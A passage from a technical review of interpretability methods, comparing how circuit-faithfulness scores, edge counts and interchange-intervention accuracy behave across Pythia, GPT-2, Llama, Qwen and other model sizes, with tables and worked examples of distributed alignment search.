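Because k is a share, both summaries tend to give larger models better scores. Suppose that a task depends on only 1,000 edges and that f is zero until all of them are included. Then f stays at zero until k reaches 0.1 in a model with 10,000 edges, but only until k reaches 0.001 in a model with a million. CMD would fall from about 0.1 to about 0.001 even though the mechanism had not changed.

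### Which circuit counts as the same one

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a list of specific heads. A head in a larger model has no special relation to the head with the same layer and head index in GPT-2 small, so anyone who tests "the same circuit" in the larger model must decide what to keep the same.

Researchers could keep the heads' roles fixed. For IOI, this means searching the larger model for heads that attend to the earlier name and copy it, and including all of them, however many there are. A low score would then count against the algorithm itself, provided the researcher has identified every head that plays a part in it. To label heads in the Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues applied cut-offs to statistics such as the share of attention that goes to the previous token. A rule like this excludes heads that fall just below the cut-off and heads that do the same job through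 a different attention pattern.

Researchers could also learn a mapping from the small model's components to the large model's. A low score may then reflect a poor mapping.

The most common approach is to run a new search in each model. The researcher then needs a rule for where to stop adding edges, such as a fixed number of edges, a fixed share of them, or a fixed level of faithfulness. An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a small model has 10,000 edges and that its best 300 reach a faithfulness of 85%. A larger model has 100,000 edges, and the same search gives these results:

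| Edges kept in the larger model | Share of its edges | Faithfulness | What matches the small model | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3% | 55% | Number of edges | Falls 30 points |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 85% | Faithfulness | None |
| 3,000 | 3% | 92% | Share of edges | Rises 7 points |

All three rows describe the same curve in the same model. When faithfulness is fixed, the score cannot fall if the search runs until it reaches the target, so the result is the size of the circuit. Even then, it is unclear whether the larger model has the larger circuit, because its circuit needs five times as many edges as the smaller model's but only half the share of the model's total edges.

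Recent studies use different rules to choose circuit size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* takes the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness in GPT-2 small and in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, takes the smallest that reaches 80%, adding 10,000 edges at a time. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness at 5% of the edges and shows how it varies with circuit size. These results are not directly comparable. A step of 10,000 edges is less than 1% of the graph in the models that *GKnow* studies, but it would be almost a third of the graph in GPT-2 small, even if each head's query, key and value inputs count as separate edges.

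The number of edges also does not simply follow the number of parameters. The edge counts for five Pythia models come from Bayat Makou and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated.

| Model | Edges in the graph | 500 edges as a share | 5% as a number of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 38% | 66 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 4.4% | 573 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.6% | 4,029 |
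| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 5.0% | 500 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.6% | 4,029 |

A limit of 500 edges allows a larger share of the edges in Pythia-1B than in Pythia-410M, even though Pythia-410M has fewer than half as many parameters. Scores at a fixed number of edges could therefore dip at 410M and recover at 1B when plotted against parameter count, merely because the models divide their computation into heads and layers differently.

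Comparing circuits with the same number of edges in both models makes sense if the goal is to measure how much of a model a person would have to inspect. Comparing circuits with the same share of each model's edges is harder to justify, because it assumes that a task should take up the same proportion of any model. Publishing the full curve of faithfulness against number of edges, along with the total number of edges in the graph, lets readers apply whichever rule they need.

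### When the threshold decides the order

When two models are compared at a fixed level of faithfulness, the choice of level can change the result. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared two models of the same size, so their total number of edges could not be the cause of such a change. Both started as GPT-2 small and were trained further on the same billion tokens. One received ordinary training and the other received adversarial training, which also penalises errors on inputs that an attack has slightly altered to raise the model's loss. After this training, both still completed more than 99% of IOI sentences correctly.

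Elimadi ranked the 32,491 edges of each model with EAP-IG and recorded the first circuit size on a fixed grid that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, the two tie at 80% and 85%, and the adversarially trained model has a much smaller circuit at 90% and 95%. The ordinary model scores better on the area under the whole curve, with the number of edges on a logarithmic scale, at 0.87 against 0.60.

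The large gaps in circuit size come from small differences in faithfulness. At 1,000 edges, the ordinary model scores 0.87 and the adversarially trained model 0.91. The ordinary model's curve then rises only from 0.89 at 2,000 edges to 0.91 at 8,000, so moving the threshold by two percentage points can quadruple the size of its circuit. Adding edges can also lower faithfulness. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges but drops to 0.92 at 4,000, and a table that lists only where each curve first crosses a threshold does not show this drop. The grid of edge counts is also coarse, so at the 95% threshold the true ratio between the two circuit sizes could be anywhere from 4 to 16.

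The advantage of adversarial training at 90% and 95% is fairly well supported. It appeared in all four adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks, and in another pair trained on different text. The reversal at 70% is less secure, because in that other pair the adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit at 70% too. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as only part of a circuit and bases the study's claims on the higher thresholds. The study includes only one task on which the models perform equally well. It also covers only one model size, so it provides no evidence about scale. But if the threshold matters this much between two models with identical graphs, comparing model sizes at a single threshold provides weak evidence.

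### Carrying scores from a small model to a large one

Shao and colleagues developed a way to learn the mapping between two models, which they call Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA). They first score the importance of every head and MLP in the smaller model for a task, which gives a row of numbers s. A matrix W turns s into a score for every component of the larger model, and a further function squeezes each score into a number g between 0 and 1. That number sets how much of each component's clean activation survives:

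activation = g · clean + (1 − g) · counterfactual

Training adjusts W to keep the larger model's output close to normal, as measured by KL divergence, and penalizes the average g so that W does not keep everything. DFA therefore still needs many runs of the larger model, but a researcher can reuse W for new tasks.

If the team trains and tests W on a single task, success is weak evidence that the two models correspond. The matrix W from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to the 3-billion one has 528 × 700 entries, enough to turn one row of numbers into any other, so training it may amount to little more than training a mask on the larger model. In a stricter test, the team trained W on five tasks and applied it to a sixth. For this pair of models, the mapped circuits had an average CPR of 0.44, compared with 0.25 for an untrained W and 0.38 for circuits the team found by applying a gradient-based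 method directly to the larger model.

The source scores do contribute something. Shuffling s before applying W lowered the CPR from 0.48 to 0.27 on multiple-choice questions, but only from 0.47 to 0.40 on easy science questions. On three of the six tasks, beating the direct method mainly shows that the direct method failed, because it scored between 0.25 and 0.28, close to the bottom of the scale.

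Shao and colleagues report that transfer weakens for larger gaps in size and for Qwen-2.5 models. Their main evidence is the ratio between the scores of the best mapped circuit and the direct one on multiple-choice questions. The last column of this table gives the ratio recalculated after subtracting the score of an untrained W from both scores.

| Models | Mapped CPR | Direct CPR | Ratio | Ratio above baseline |
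|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Within Llama-3, the mapped score hardly changes. The ratio halves because the direct method does far better on the 8B model than on the 3B one. These results are evidence against the team's suggestion that the direct method becomes less reliable as models grow. Mapping from 3B to 8B also worked slightly worse than mapping from 1B to 8B, so the gap in model size does not explain the pattern. For Qwen-2.5, the mapped circuits are barely better than those from an untrained W, even between 0.5B and 1.5B.

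The team also tried the mapping on GPT-2, where the small model does well on only one of the six tasks, IOI. In GPT-2 medium, the direct method had a CPR of 1.42 on IOI, so circuits of many sizes favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The circuit mapped from GPT-2 small scored 0.25 in the stricter test and 0.22 when W was trained on IOI itself. The mapping therefore recovered essentially nothing on the task whose circuit researchers know best. GPT-2 medium may do the task differently, and a single importance score per component may also be too crude to map a circuit from one model to another.

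## Patching scores measured at several model sizes

Most of the evidence on how patching scores change with size within one model family comes from two studies of the Pythia models. One found that circuits grow with the model, and the other found that they take up a shrinking share of it. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from what each study held fixed. Studies of larger models either mix families or cover only one model.

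### Circuit size at a fixed level of faithfulness

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on IOI and three other tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour numbers above 32. In subject-verb agreement, it should follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is". The gendered-pronoun task measures whether the model refers back to a man's name with "he" or "she". All the models except the smallest perform about equally well on these tasks by the end of training, so differences between their circuits are unlikely to come from differences in ability.

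To hold faithfulness fixed, the team ranked the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that kept 80% of the model's performance, up to a limit of 5% of the edges. It counted the nodes in these circuits and averaged the counts over the checkpoints saved during training. Node count rose with model size on every task, with correlations of 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns.

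These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for the greater-than task does. The averages also include early checkpoints, where the models could not yet do the tasks and where, as the team acknowledges, the circuits mean little. Pythia-70M never learns IOI but still supplies one of the six points.

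Larger models also have more nodes. In these six models, the total number of heads and MLPs has a correlation of about 0.90 with the number of parameters. A search that kept the same fraction of nodes in every model would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.90 between circuit size and number of parameters on every task, even if the mechanism stayed the same. The limit of 5% of the edges adds to this effect because it allows bigger circuits in bigger models. The results suggest that larger models need more components for the same task, but don't show whether those models need a larger share of their components.

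### The steps of the IOI circuit in larger models

For IOI, Tigges and colleagues also made a comparison with the heads' roles fixed. They first worked out the circuit in Pythia-160M by hand and found three steps much like those in GPT-2 small: the induction heads feed into the S-inhibition heads, the S-inhibition heads feed into the name movers, and the name movers and copy-suppression heads feed into the logits. In Pythia, the copy-suppression heads do not rely on the S-inhibition heads.

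The team then scored each step with path patching. To score the second step, for example, it ablated the S-inhibition heads' contribution through the name movers and measured the drop in the logit difference. It divided this by the drop from ablating every head that could affect the name movers. A score of 100% would mean that the S-inhibition heads account for the whole effect.

From 160M to 2.8B, the scores generally stayed above 50%, and those for the last step stayed above 70%. The models differed mainly in the first step, where Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the circuits of the larger models and GPT-2 small.

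This is probably the best evidence that a mechanism found in a small language model carries over to larger ones, but the test was fairly lenient. The team selected heads separately in each model and kept only those that behaved as expected and whose ablation lowered the logit difference, so some effect was guaranteed. A step could also fall from 90% in one model to 55% in another and still be "generally above 50%", even though almost half of its effect would then come from heads outside the description. All the tasks were easy enough for small models, and the team cautions that harder tasks, which may have more possible solutions, could show different trends.

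### One copying task, several trends

Bayat Makou and colleagues collected a wider range of scores on a single task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and should predict the target. The counterfactual replaces the repeated words with random ones. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models under five conditions: four bands of word frequency and a mixture that follows the natural frequencies. They did three runs per condition, which produced 15 circuits for each model.

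The number of edges and the level of faithfulness both differed across models. For each model, the team tried 11 values of the pruning threshold τ and picked one that balanced a small circuit against a low KL divergence. In the table below, the number of edges is calculated from the average share, and the KL divergence is for the circuit that the team used to choose τ. The last column shows the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges as the ACDC circuits.

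| Model | Share of edges kept | Number of edges | KL divergence | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 410 | 0.24 | 42% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.28 | 92% | 15% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 3,550 | 0.29 | 96% | 9% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 910 | 0.48 | 93% | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 2,260 | 0.50 | 88% | 2% |

Faithfulness gets worse with size or stays roughly the same, depending on the column. The KL divergence doubles, and EAP-IG accuracy falls with each increase in model size. ACDC accuracy stays between 88% and 96% for models that can do the task. The intact Pythia-70M does it correctly on only 30% to 67% of prompts. In larger models, the circuits make up a smaller share of the model, but their number of edges rises and falls, mostly with the number of heads.

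The rise in KL divergence may reflect, at least in part, the higher thresholds used for the larger models rather than their size. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have almost the same total number of edges, and Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have exactly the same number, so comparing the models within each pair controls for edge count. The larger model's KL divergence is about 70% higher in each pair, but its threshold is also 2.5 times as high, and a higher threshold makes ACDC remove more edges and accept a worse match.

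That difference in τ is one step on the team's grid, and one step typically changes a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. In each pair, the larger model's circuit is smaller by a factor of only about 1.6, so with equal thresholds it would probably have been the larger of the two. The larger model's KL divergence would also have been lower than the table shows, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether the gap would have closed.

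EAP-IG accuracy falls for a different reason. Its ranking of edges gets worse relative to ACDC's as the models grow. To reach half of the full model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC used in Pythia-70M, but five times as many in Pythia-1.4B. ACDC's results show that an accurate circuit of the same size exists, but a study that used only EAP-IG at these sizes would have reported a collapse in accuracy.

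This raises a question about the node counts in the other Pythia study, because Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG in models up to 2.8B. However, their measure was easier to satisfy, since a circuit for IOI only has to favour one name over another, while a circuit for the copying task has to rank the right word above every other token. Tigges and colleagues also built their circuits with a greedy search, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the top-ranked edges, which may not connect. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), who introduced EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found that greedy search gives more faithful circuits than taking the top-ranked edges. They developed the method on GPT-2 small and repeated the work in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, but they did so to compare search methods within a model, not to test whether faithfulness falls with size.

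Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main parts of their analysis on subject-verb agreement, with separately chosen thresholds. On average, the circuits kept about 90% to 94% of the full model's accuracy, with no sign of collapse at larger sizes.

| Model | Edges in the agreement circuit | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 2.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 99 | 0.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 133 | 0.2% |
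| Pythia-1B | 151 | 1.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 386 | 0.5% |

Here the number of edges rises with each increase in model size, even from 410M to 1B, where the total number of available edges falls by a factor of eight. This fits the finding that larger models use more components for the same task, and the number of heads cannot easily explain it. Changing the threshold can alter the edge count by far more than the gap between 133 and 151, but the rise from 30 to 386 is harder to attribute to the choice of threshold.

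### Edges that every circuit shares

Researchers often compare circuits by the edges they share. In the copying task, this measure falls more steeply with model size than any other. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges that appeared in all five conditions as a circuit of their own. These edges recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M, then 67%, 53% and 45% in successively larger models, and 14% in Pythia-1.4B. By contrast, the larger set of edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70M.

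A simple probability model shows how both results can hold. Suppose that a search finds each useful edge with the same probability in each condition, independently of the others. If that probability is 95%, then 77% of the useful edges appear in all five circuits (the strict core) and 99.9% appear in at least three (the majority core). If it drops to 80%, the strict core falls to 33% of the useful edges, but the majority core falls only to 94%. A modest loss of consistency in the search can therefore more than halve the strict core and leave the majority core almost intact. Real searches do not choose edges independently, but the effect is in the same direction.

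The search becomes less consistent as model size increases. In Pythia-70M, about 70% of a circuit's edges reappeared in all three runs of the same condition, compared with only 21% to 27% in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from one run still worked equally well on the prompts of another, with accuracy between 99% and 102% of the original, so the edges that vary must be largely interchangeable.

Tigges and colleagues found the opposite trend in a related measure. During training, the set of nodes in a circuit changed less in larger models than in smaller ones. The two findings are compatible if larger models keep using the same heads but have more paths between them, so that each search finds different edges. The opposite trends could also come from differences in task and search method between the studies.

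The method of testing the shared edges affects the score even more than the rule for choosing them. The 14% for Pythia-1.4B corresponds to an accuracy of 12% under edge-level evaluation, which the more lenient source-level evaluation raises to about 97%. In Pythia-70M, source-level evaluation raises accuracy only from about 30% to 51%. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for the shared edges therefore falls by more than half under edge-level evaluation but nearly doubles under source-level evaluation. Most circuit studies use source-level evaluation, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, so an edge-level decline could easily go unnoticed.

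### Testing whether different edges do different work

The shrinking core could mean that larger models handle rare and common words with separate mechanisms. To test this, the team added the edges found in only one frequency band to the strict core and measured accuracy on every band. Specialised edges would improve accuracy mainly on their own band.

In Pythia-1.4B, the supposedly specialised edges raised accuracy on their own band by 76 percentage points and on the other bands by 73. The same number of random edges added about one point. In Pythia-70M, the gains were 12 and 10 points. Pythia-1.4B's circuits therefore look the most specialised, but its edges are also the most interchangeable. The edges' small advantage on their own band was statistically detectable under resample ablation in all five models, but it did not grow with model size.

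Finding no difference is only informative if the method could have found one. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which to use. One rule required the model to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, and the other required it to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads broke only the copying and ablating MLPs broke only the memorised answers. This confirmed, before any search for circuits, that the two rules used separate mechanisms in those six models.

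The same procedure then separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits from repeated runs on one rule shared 79% of their combined edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Edges specific to one rule didn't help on the other, and on average were slightly harmful.

The control makes it likely that the method can detect some differences, but it was an easy case because the models had four layers and the two rules used different types of component. A model with over a billion parameters might process rare words through slightly different heads of the same type, and the control gives little indication of whether the procedure would detect that. The team also estimates that its transfer test could miss differences smaller than about one to three percentage points.

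Nobody can run this test directly between two models, which is the harder problem for studying the effect of model size. An experimenter can take an edge from a rare-word circuit and add it to a common-word circuit in the same model, but cannot take an edge from Pythia-160M and add it to Pythia-1.4B. The test does show that low edge overlap is weak evidence of a different mechanism, and that it is even weaker evidence in larger models.

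### Scores across model families

The MIB benchmark includes larger models, but each of its four models comes from a different family. Mueller and colleagues fixed the shares of edges that each circuit may keep, and summarised the results as CMD, where 0 is best, and CPR, where higher is better. This table gives the scores for EAP-IG, the best method on average, on three tasks: IOI, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy school science questions. Each cell shows CMD, then CPR.

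| Model | IOI | Colour questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (117M) | 0.03 / 1.85 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | – |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 / 3.20 | 0.06 / 1.64 | 0.04 / 1.53 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 / 2.08 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.11 / 1.04 |

The IOI scores show no sign that circuits match the model less well as size increases. The Llama model, almost 70 times the size of GPT-2 small, has the best CMD on IOI but the worst on the multiple-choice tasks. The four models also differ in architecture and training data, so neither pattern can be attributed to scale.

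It is also hard to learn much from the IOI scores, because a CMD of 0.01 leaves hardly any room for improvement and setting circuit size as a fixed share of a model's edges favours larger models. The smallest circuit in the benchmark, for example, has about 11 edges in GPT-2 small and more than 500 in the Llama model, counting one edge per pair of components.

The choice of search method can change the score more than the choice of model. For the science questions, Llama's CMD is 0.11 with the version of EAP-IG in the table, which blends the two input prompts, and 0.30 with a version that blends internal activations instead. Gemma's CMD is 0.04 with both, so Llama's is roughly three or seven times Gemma's, depending on the version.

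On IOI, exact patching, which EAP-IG approximates, has a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, although EAP-IG does equally well in both. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching is slow, which forced them to use fewer examples. If so, a larger model could score worse simply because it takes longer to test. They also note that exact patching measures edges one at a time and may miss the effects of ablating many together.

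The benchmark supports comparing methods on the same model and task. Scores for different models and tasks are on different scales, so its public leaderboard maps each score to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging them.

A 2025 competition added more methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams in the circuit track. Its tabulated results mostly cover only the two smallest models, which were the required ones according to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing one of the entries.

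On IOI, two entries give very different results for the step from GPT-2 small to Qwen-2.5 0.5B. One scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges, and its CMD rises from 0.02 to 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of a random ranking. The entry by Mondorf and colleagues averages the scores of three gradient methods and one form of mask training, and its CMD goes from 0.03 to 0.02. This low score shows that a good circuit can be found in the larger model, though a researcher using only the first method would conclude that the circuit had become much harder to isolate.

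Only one entry in the tables extends to the Llama model. It keeps edges whose effect has a consistent sign across resamples of the data. On the colour questions in Llama, its CMD is 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG, which suggests a much worse match, but its CPR is better, at 1.22 against 1.05. The two methods are within 0.01 of each other on CMD in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models, and a large gap appears only at 8 billion parameters.

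Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since each test set of colour questions has only 50 examples. One of Mondorf and colleagues' ensembles had a CPR of 0.99 on the public set and 0.79 on the private one, with the same model and task. That gap of 0.20 is larger than the difference of 0.11 between Qwen and Llama in the table above. Part of the 0.20 gap may come from the software, because the team could not exactly reproduce the benchmark's baselines.

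### Circuits made of features

A circuit can also be made of features from sparse autoencoders instead of heads and MLPs, as in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024). A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as a small number of active features, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

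Hanna and Mueller studied garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards one structure and then turn out to have another. If "After the politician signed the bill" is followed by a comma, the bill is what the politician signed, but if it is followed by "was", the bill is the subject of a new clause. They measured the difference in probability between the two continuations. In a second type of sentence, which begins like "The guitarist knew the song", the song may be what the guitarist knew or the subject of a new clause.

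In Pythia-70M, the circuit for the first type of sentence had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. The circuit for the second type had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. In Gemma-2-2B, the two circuits scored 0.07 and 0.23, respectively. On the simplest reading, faithfulness drops sharply between 70 million and 2 billion parameters for the first type and barely changes for the second.

A circuit that scores 3.48 is no more faithful than one with a low score, since it probably lacks features that counteract the ones it includes. Hanna and Mueller take scores far from 1 as a sign that important features are missing. They kept only features with an estimated effect above a cut-off and interpreted every feature in the Pythia circuits by hand, which limits how many features a circuit can usefully contain. They say a circuit needs many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M, and over a thousand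 in Gemma-2-2B, to score close to 1.

That last comparison is more useful than the scores because it matches the models on faithfulness rather than on a cut-off. It again suggests that the larger model needs more parts, but it cannot isolate the effect of size. The two models come from different families and have different autoencoders, and an autoencoder with finer features would by itself increase the number of parts.

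### Above 10 billion parameters

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues took circuit discovery to a larger model in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). They applied Edge Pruning, a form of mask training, to Code Llama 13B, a model for writing code. The model had to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "not (True and False)", with either instructions or worked examples in the prompt. For each type of prompt, they found a circuit that matched the full model's performance with less than 0.04% of its edges. The two circuits overlapped substantially.

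This result is good evidence that a small, faithful circuit can exist in a model with 13 billion parameters, at least for a narrow task. It does not show whether faithfulness scores fall as models get larger, because there is no matching result for a smaller Code Llama model. The circuit is also larger than the percentage suggests. A model of this shape has well over a million edges, so 0.04% of them is still several hundred.

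Researchers have studied circuits in larger models, including DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, but only one model at a time. There seems to be no published comparison of circuit faithfulness across sizes that includes a model with 27 billion parameters or more. The Pythia evidence on whole circuits within one model family only covers models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

### The results side by side

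The table below lists the main comparisons. It includes Venkatesh's head counts, which extend to a larger Pythia model but test necessity instead of sufficiency.

| Study | Models | Task | Comparison rule | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | Four simple tasks | 80% faithfulness | Number of nodes tends to rise |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | IOI | Same roles for heads | Step scores generally stay above 50% |
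| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | Copying | Threshold chosen for each model | Share of edges falls from 31% to 2.8%, KL divergence doubles, accuracy holds above 70M |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | Copying | EAP-IG with ACDC's number of edges | Accuracy falls from 24% to 2% |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | Copying | Edges found in all five conditions | Share of circuit accuracy falls from 71% to 14% |
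| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Pythia, 160M to 1.4B | Copying | Edges found in at least three conditions | No change, with nearly all accuracy recovered |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | Agreement | Threshold chosen for each model | Edges rise from 30 to 386, accuracy holds |
| Venkatesh | Pythia, 1.4B and 6.9B | Copying | Loss of 80% of the behaviour | Heads to ablate rise from 22 to 28 |
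| Mueller and colleagues | Four families, 117M to 8B | IOI and multiple choice | Same shares of edges | CMD steady on IOI, worst in the largest model on multiple choice |
| Arad and colleagues | GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI | Same shares of edges | CMD steady or far worse, depending on the method |
| Hanna and Mueller | Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B | Garden-path sentences | Faithfulness close to 1 | Features needed rise from many hundreds to over a thousand |
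| Bhaskar and colleagues | Code Llama 13B | Boolean expressions | Performance of the full model | One size only, with under 0.04% of edges kept |

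## Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search by model size

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how many components the circuit may keep, which makes large and small models hard to compare. An interchange intervention avoids this problem because it tests whether the model computes a particular quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition. Researchers change that quantity inside the model and check whether the answer changes to match. They can run the same test on models of very different shapes. However, they now usually train a search procedure to find where the model stores the quantity, and a larger model may give that search more ways to succeed even if the model doesn't compute the quantity.

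### Changing one variable

The test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm accurately summarises a complicated system. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) pair each variable in the algorithm with some of the network's activations. A function τ translates the values of those activations into a value of the variable. The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every set of new values i for the activations,

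τ(N run on x, with activations set to i) = A run on τ(x), with variables set to τ(i)

Changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm.

Nobody can check every possible change, so researchers use values that the activations take on other inputs. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. Its carry variable is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. One test goes as follows:

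1. Take a base input, 17 + 25. The carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Take a source input, 30 + 47. The carry is 0.
3. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry set to 0. It now answers 32.
4. Run the network on 17 + 25, but replace the activations paired with the carry by their values from 30 + 47.
5. Count a success if the network also answers 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm agree:

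IIA = pairs with the same answer after the swap / all pairs tested

Even a swap that does nothing can get a fairly high IIA. If two additions have the same carry, the algorithm predicts no change, so a swap with no effect counts as correct. With random pairs, this happens about half the time. Mueller and colleagues therefore choose half of their pairs so that the carry must change, such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71. A swap with no effect would then score only about 25%.

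### Learning a rotation

Early studies paired each variable with its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail in a network that checks whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four input combinations. Suppose a researcher pairs h₁ with the first input. On the base input (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. Replacing h₁ with its value from the source input (1, 1) changes it to 0.60. The algorithm's output should now be "true" because both inputs count as 1, but the sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

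This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA for this pairing is 94%. A swap with no effect would score 75%. A pairing that mixes up the two inputs can still score above 90%.

The two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back, one coordinate equals x₁ and the other equals x₂, and swapping the first coordinate passes all 16 tests. In a real model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

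1. Choose a layer and a token position, and record the activation vectors h_b and h_s for the base and source inputs. Each has d numbers.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them (and may also reflect them).
3. Replace k coordinates of the rotated base vector with the same coordinates of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back with R⁻¹ and let the rest of the model run.
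5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the answer that the algorithm predicts more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.

If k is 1, the swap changes the activation along a single direction a, a vector of length 1:

h_new = h_b + (a · h_s − a · h_b) a

DAS reached an IIA of 100% in both of Geiger and colleagues' main experiments, but the two networks worked differently. One took two pairs of inputs and checked whether each pair was equal and whether the two results agreed. Its activations represented whether each pair was equal, but not the inputs themselves. The other was a language model that judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. DAS found a perfect match for the variable "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal". But those activations could be separated into a representation of each word, so the model had stored the two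 words and not yet the relation between them. A small model and a large one could differ in this way and both score 100%.

### Boundless DAS and a price question

DAS requires the researcher to choose k. For an activation vector of 1,024 numbers, an exhaustive search would take 1,024 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate i has a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source's value enters the swap:

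weight(i) = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the boundaries b₁ and b₂ while the experimenter gradually lowers β. Lowering β sharpens the edges until the coordinates between the boundaries have weights near 1 and all others have weights near 0.

The team applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and the model should answer "yes" if the amount is in the range. Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time. The team tested four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly.

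| Variable in the algorithm | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | about 0.50 | 0.85 or higher |
| The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | about 0.50 | 0.85 or higher |
| The midpoint of the range | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |
| The range itself | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |

For the first algorithm, suppose the base range is 1.30 to 8.55 dollars and the amount is 3.50, so the answer is "yes". In the source, the range is 5.00 to 9.00 and the amount is 4.00, which is below the lower limit. Putting the source's value of the variable into the base run should change the base answer to "no".

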